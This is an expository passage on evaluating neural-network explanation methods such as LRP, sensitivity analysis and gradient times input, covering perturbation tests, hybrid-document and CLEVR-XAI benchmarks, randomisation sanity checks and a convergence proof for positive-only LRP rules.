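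As a secondary measure, the 2015 paper reports the size of the heatmaps as compressed image files. On ImageNet, the average PNG file was 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity analysis. Smaller files indicate less noise, but they don't show that the highlighted pixels mattered to the classifier, since a heatmap with a single coloured pixel, chosen at random, would be smaller still.

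On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's slopes were unreliable there because it had learned from MIT Places, whose pictures are somewhat different. On the MIT Places images, the same network's sensitivity heatmaps did better than a random order, at least for the first patches.

Sensitivity analysis can also fall below random for a simpler reason. Take the linear classifier f(x) = 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 3x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1, so that the score is 2. Setting the top-ranked input to zero gives:

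| Ranking | Input removed | New score |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | x₁ | −2 |
| Random | Any of the three | 1.33 on average |
| Sensitivity analysis | x₂ | 7 |

Sensitivity analysis removes x₂ because it has the largest weight, even though x₂ was lowering the score. A method does well on this test if it finds inputs whose removal lowers the score. Sensitivity analysis was not designed to find those inputs, so it is easy to outperform here.

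In Gu and colleagues' patch test on VGG16, Guided Backpropagation lowered the score more than ordinary LRP did, although its output hardly depends on the class. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends comparing methods with both a random order and a brute-force search for the most damaging order. Without the upper limit from such a search, a large AOPC could still be far below the highest possible value.

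Samek and colleagues concede that a score of zero does not mark maximal uncertainty in these networks with many classes, and they believe this slightly disadvantaged LRP. But AOPC depends only on the order of the patches, so doubling every patch's relevance, or adding the same amount to each, would not change the result. The test therefore can't show whether an explanation's relevances have the right zero point or the right size.

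AOPC also doesn't separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the classifier. When Samek and colleagues tested a network at several stages of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, AOPC tended to rise with the network's performance. Comparing AOPC across networks can therefore be misleading.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using the convolutional newsgroup network with two-word filters. They selected the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted words by setting the numbers that represent them to zero.

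Samek, Wiegand and Müller deleted words from posts that the network had classified correctly, starting with the words most relevant to the correct topic. Accuracy fell fastest when LRP was used to rank the words, more slowly with sensitivity analysis and slowest with random deletion. They report using 4,154 posts, probably those of the 4,963 that the network had classified correctly.

For the misclassified posts, Arras and colleagues deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the correct topic. Choosing the words by LRP raised accuracy the most, and choosing them by sensitivity analysis did worse than deleting words at random, as in the later LSTM test on film reviews. As with the photographs, the paper shows the differences as curves without stating their size.

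*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* repeated both experiments with filters of one, two and three words, deleting up to 50 words per post. It added a third, which deleted the words most relevant to the network's wrong answer, and here too accuracy rose fastest with LRP. In the experiment with correctly classified posts, the networks with longer filters lost accuracy faster than the one with one-word filters, probably because deleting a word also changes how they process the neighbouring words.

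In posts on three topics, LRP and sensitivity analysis usually ranked the same word as most relevant, but they had the same top two words only 42.6 percent of the time. Most of LRP's advantage in accuracy must therefore come from words further down the list, where sensitivity analysis starts to mix evidence for and against the topic.

### What replaces the missing input

The score can also fall because the altered input, such as a photograph with a hundred squares of random colours, is unlike anything in the training data. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* warns that the network's predictions for such images may be unreliable. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) makes the same objection to deleting words, which leaves broken sentences.

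The problem is probably milder for the newsgroup networks than for photographs. Their input also used zeros for words missing from the word2vec vocabulary, so a deleted word was represented in the same way as an unknown one. The training documents contained unknown words, though not fifty of them in place of the topic words.

The value that replaces an input also acts as a reference point. Consider two pixels in a linear classifier:

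| Pixel | Weight | Value | Average value | Fall if set to 0 | Fall if set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The basic rule gives A a relevance of 1.8 and B a relevance of 1. These relevances pass a test that replaces pixels with zeros and fail one that replaces them with their averages. Relevances measured from the average would fail the first test and pass the second. Neither set is wrong about the classifier, but each matches a different test.

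Samek and colleagues chose random colours to avoid depending on one particular replacement. They consider a region relevant if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Their test still compares the image with noise rather than with an input on which the classifier is undecided.

Another test, Remove and Retrain, avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on the altered images. The test replaces the most relevant pixels in every image with average colours, then compares the new network's accuracy with the accuracy when randomly chosen pixels are replaced instead. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* describes this test and objects that the new network is not the one whose predictions needed explaining.

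For example, a correct heatmap for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag might lead researchers to remove the tag from every picture. A retrained classifier could then learn to use the horse instead, and its accuracy might hardly fall. The tag would be rated unimportant in the test, although the original classifier relied on it.

### Documents stitched together from several sources

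Some tests leave the inputs intact and use cases in which researchers know where the evidence should be. Poerner and colleagues built hybrid documents by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining ten at a time. If a network assigns such a document to medicine, the relevance method scores a hit when the most relevant word comes from a sentence originally posted in the medicine group.

They used about 7,550 hybrid documents made from Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative, and between 3,022 and 3,230 made from newsgroup posts on twenty topics. They discarded documents whose predicted class matched none of the sentences. As a separate check, they used newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. For a convolutional network, the shares of hits were:

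| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Words marked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 86% | 89% | 79% |
| Gradient times input, score | 86% | 89% | 79% |
| Gradient times input, probability | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| DeepLIFT | 87% | 89% | 80% |
| LIMSSE | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| Length of the gradient, score | 68% | 79% | 74% |
| Removing one word at a time | 61% | 82% | 65% |
| Random word | 66% | 21% | 8% |

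LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, runs the network on 3,000 short excerpts from the text and fits a linear model to the network's scores. Ranking words by the length of the gradient gives the same order as sensitivity analysis.

LRP clearly finds words that matter, but its results are exactly the same as those of gradient times input, as the proof for ReLU networks predicts. Its good performance here is therefore no evidence that passing relevance backward adds anything.

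Sensitivity analysis, the method used for comparison, scores each word by the length of its gradient. On Yelp, this barely beats choosing words at random, because the length doesn't distinguish praise from complaint. On the collection with twenty topics, it does far better than chance.

Measuring relevance by removing one word at a time did worse than a random choice on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues point out that such methods can miss relevant words when a text contains more of them than the method removes at once. If a review contains both "delicious" and "wonderful", the score may hardly fall when only one of them is removed.

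The Yelp result also bears on the choice of zero point. With two classes, gradient times input ranks words the same way whether it is applied to the probability or to the difference between the two scores. Using this difference instead of a single score raised the share of hits from 86 to 95 percent. Poerner and colleagues suspect that a two-way softmax does little to make a network separate the evidence for its two classes, and they think this probably also explains LRP's lower result.

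With twenty topics, the probability did worse than the score, possibly because a word also gets credit for lowering the score of a strong competing topic, even if the word comes from the wrong sentence. The advantage of comparing classes therefore seems clearest when there are only two.

Poerner and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as exact accuracies. A positive review can contain neutral or negative sentences, so a sentence taken from one isn't necessarily positive evidence. The test also checks only the top word, so the rest of the heatmap could be wrong without lowering the result. Each sentence is intact, but the document jumps from one subject to another.

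Recurrent networks predicted whether the next verb in unaltered Wikipedia sentences should be singular or plural. When the network was right, LRP gave the subject the highest relevance in 86 to 91 percent of cases. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have picked out the subject in 66 or 67 percent.

### Questions about objects in a picture

Heatmaps for photographs are usually tested against a box or outline that someone has drawn around the object. But a network may use the background, and then a correct heatmap would fail the test. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* mentions earlier findings that image networks miss a cow on a beach and detect a "herd of sheep" on an empty green hillside. A heatmap that just marks the centre of the picture also does well on the test, because people tend to put the object there.

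The paper therefore uses computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The relevant object changes with the question and can be anywhere in the picture. There are 10,000 images, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting or comparing.

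For each question, a mask marks the pixels of the relevant objects. Two measures compare the heatmap with this mask:

- Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the mask. If the target holds 6 units of relevance, the other objects 2 and the background 2, it is 0.6.
- Rank accuracy takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the mask contains and counts the share inside it. If the mask has 400 pixels and 300 of the top 400 are inside, it is 0.75.

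Neither measure requires relevance to cover the whole object, which is sensible because a network may need only part of it. A second mask, which includes all the objects, allows a weaker check that relevance does not fall on the background.

For complicated questions, the correct mask is less obvious. Someone counting the objects to the left of a grey cube needs to see the cube and those objects, and perhaps also the others to rule them out. The benchmark offers several masks, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object selected at any step of the reasoning. Even for a simple question, the network might compare the sphere with its neighbours to decide whether it is tiny. The masks show what is needed to solve the task, and researchers have to assume that a successful network uses the same information.

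The measures also require one nonnegative value per pixel, so the benchmark combines the red, green and blue relevances in ten ways and reports the best one for each method and measure. It tunes the methods' other settings on the same questions. The results therefore show what each method can achieve when masks guide these choices, but someone explaining their own classifier has no masks. Removing the signs also prevents the benchmark from testing whether LRP separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

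A more serious gap is that the mask depends on the question but not on the answer. Sixt and Landgraf's comparison of right and wrong answers suggests that an explanation can therefore do well on this benchmark without showing why the network answered "metal" instead of "rubber".

### Why some heatmaps ignore the upper layers

Another test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. This destroys what the network has learned about its classes, so an explanation that depends on it should change. The gradient's heatmaps changed, but those of Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

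Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, whose tests in 2020 included LRP, also proved why rules with only positive fractions fail. Passing relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying the list of relevances by a matrix M. With α = 1, β = 0 and no biases, its entries are

Mᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺

Column j contains the fractions into which neuron j divides its relevance. For a network with n layers, LRP multiplies n such matrices, and column j of the product is the heatmap that would result if all the relevance started at neuron j.

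Each matrix has no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to 1. Every multiplication therefore replaces the columns with weighted averages of earlier ones, which makes them more alike. Under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. The upper layers can then change only the heatmap's overall strength, and that difference disappears when the colours are scaled.

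With the earlier fractions of 60 and 40 percent, the difference between starting on the left and starting on the right shrinks to a fifth of its previous size at each layer. After ten layers, about one ten-millionth of it remains. The conditions are needed because some networks never mix relevance between neurons. If every neuron passed all its relevance to the one directly below, the results from two starting points would remain different at any depth.

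Negative fractions can prevent the convergence. Suppose each neuron sends 2 times its relevance to the neuron directly below it and −1 times to the other, as can happen with α = 2 and β = 1:

| Layers passed | Start on the left | Start on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |

The difference between the two now triples at every layer, but the relevances also keep getting larger. Negative fractions don't guarantee that the starting point will continue to matter, though. If both neurons in a layer divided their relevance in the same way, it would stop mattering at once, whatever the signs of the fractions.

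The proof doesn't cover the basic rule either, because in a ReLU network that rule equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends on the upper weights. But the rule's heatmaps for the cat and the dog in one photograph still looked nearly the same. Composites that use the basic or epsilon rule near the output restore some dependence on the class.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* partly defends heatmaps that look similar for different classes, because an ordinary image network detects the same features for every class and combines them into separate scores only in its last layer. But a pointed ear that raises the score for "cat" may well lower the score for "dog", so its relevance should differ in sign between the two classes.

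### Doubts about the randomisation test

Several developers of LRP later criticised the randomisation test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that uninformative, noisy heatmaps can easily pass it. A heatmap of fresh random noise would change completely whenever the network changed, so it would look perfectly sensitive to the weights.

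They also argue that a correct explanation should change only partly under this test. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and features with large activations still tend to have large effects on the output. Suppose two features have activations of 10 and 1, and their new weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The stronger feature then makes the larger contribution, in absolute size, about 94 percent of the time. Its location should usually remain prominent in the heatmap, even though the network's output has become meaningless.

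This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But it doesn't refute the convergence proof, which doesn't depend on a randomised network or a measure of similarity between pictures.

### Do heatmaps help people?

A heatmap could describe a classifier correctly and still not help the person reading it. Poerner and colleagues cite two experiments on whether explanations help people, but neither tested LRP. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) measured how well different versions of LIME helped non-experts remove misleading words from a text collection. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) tested whether explanations helped non-experts tell which of two image networks was more accurate.

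Agreement with human judgement is easier to measure than what the classifier uses, but the two can differ. In the posts where an annotator had marked words, LRP's top word for the convolutional network was among them 79 percent of the time. In one disagreement, LRP gave the surname "Kolstad" relevance for electronics, but the annotator had not marked it. Of the name's 13 appearances in the newsgroup collection, 11 were in electronics posts, so the network had probably learned to use it. The benchmark would count this as a mistake by LRP, although a developer looking for accidental clues would want to see that word.
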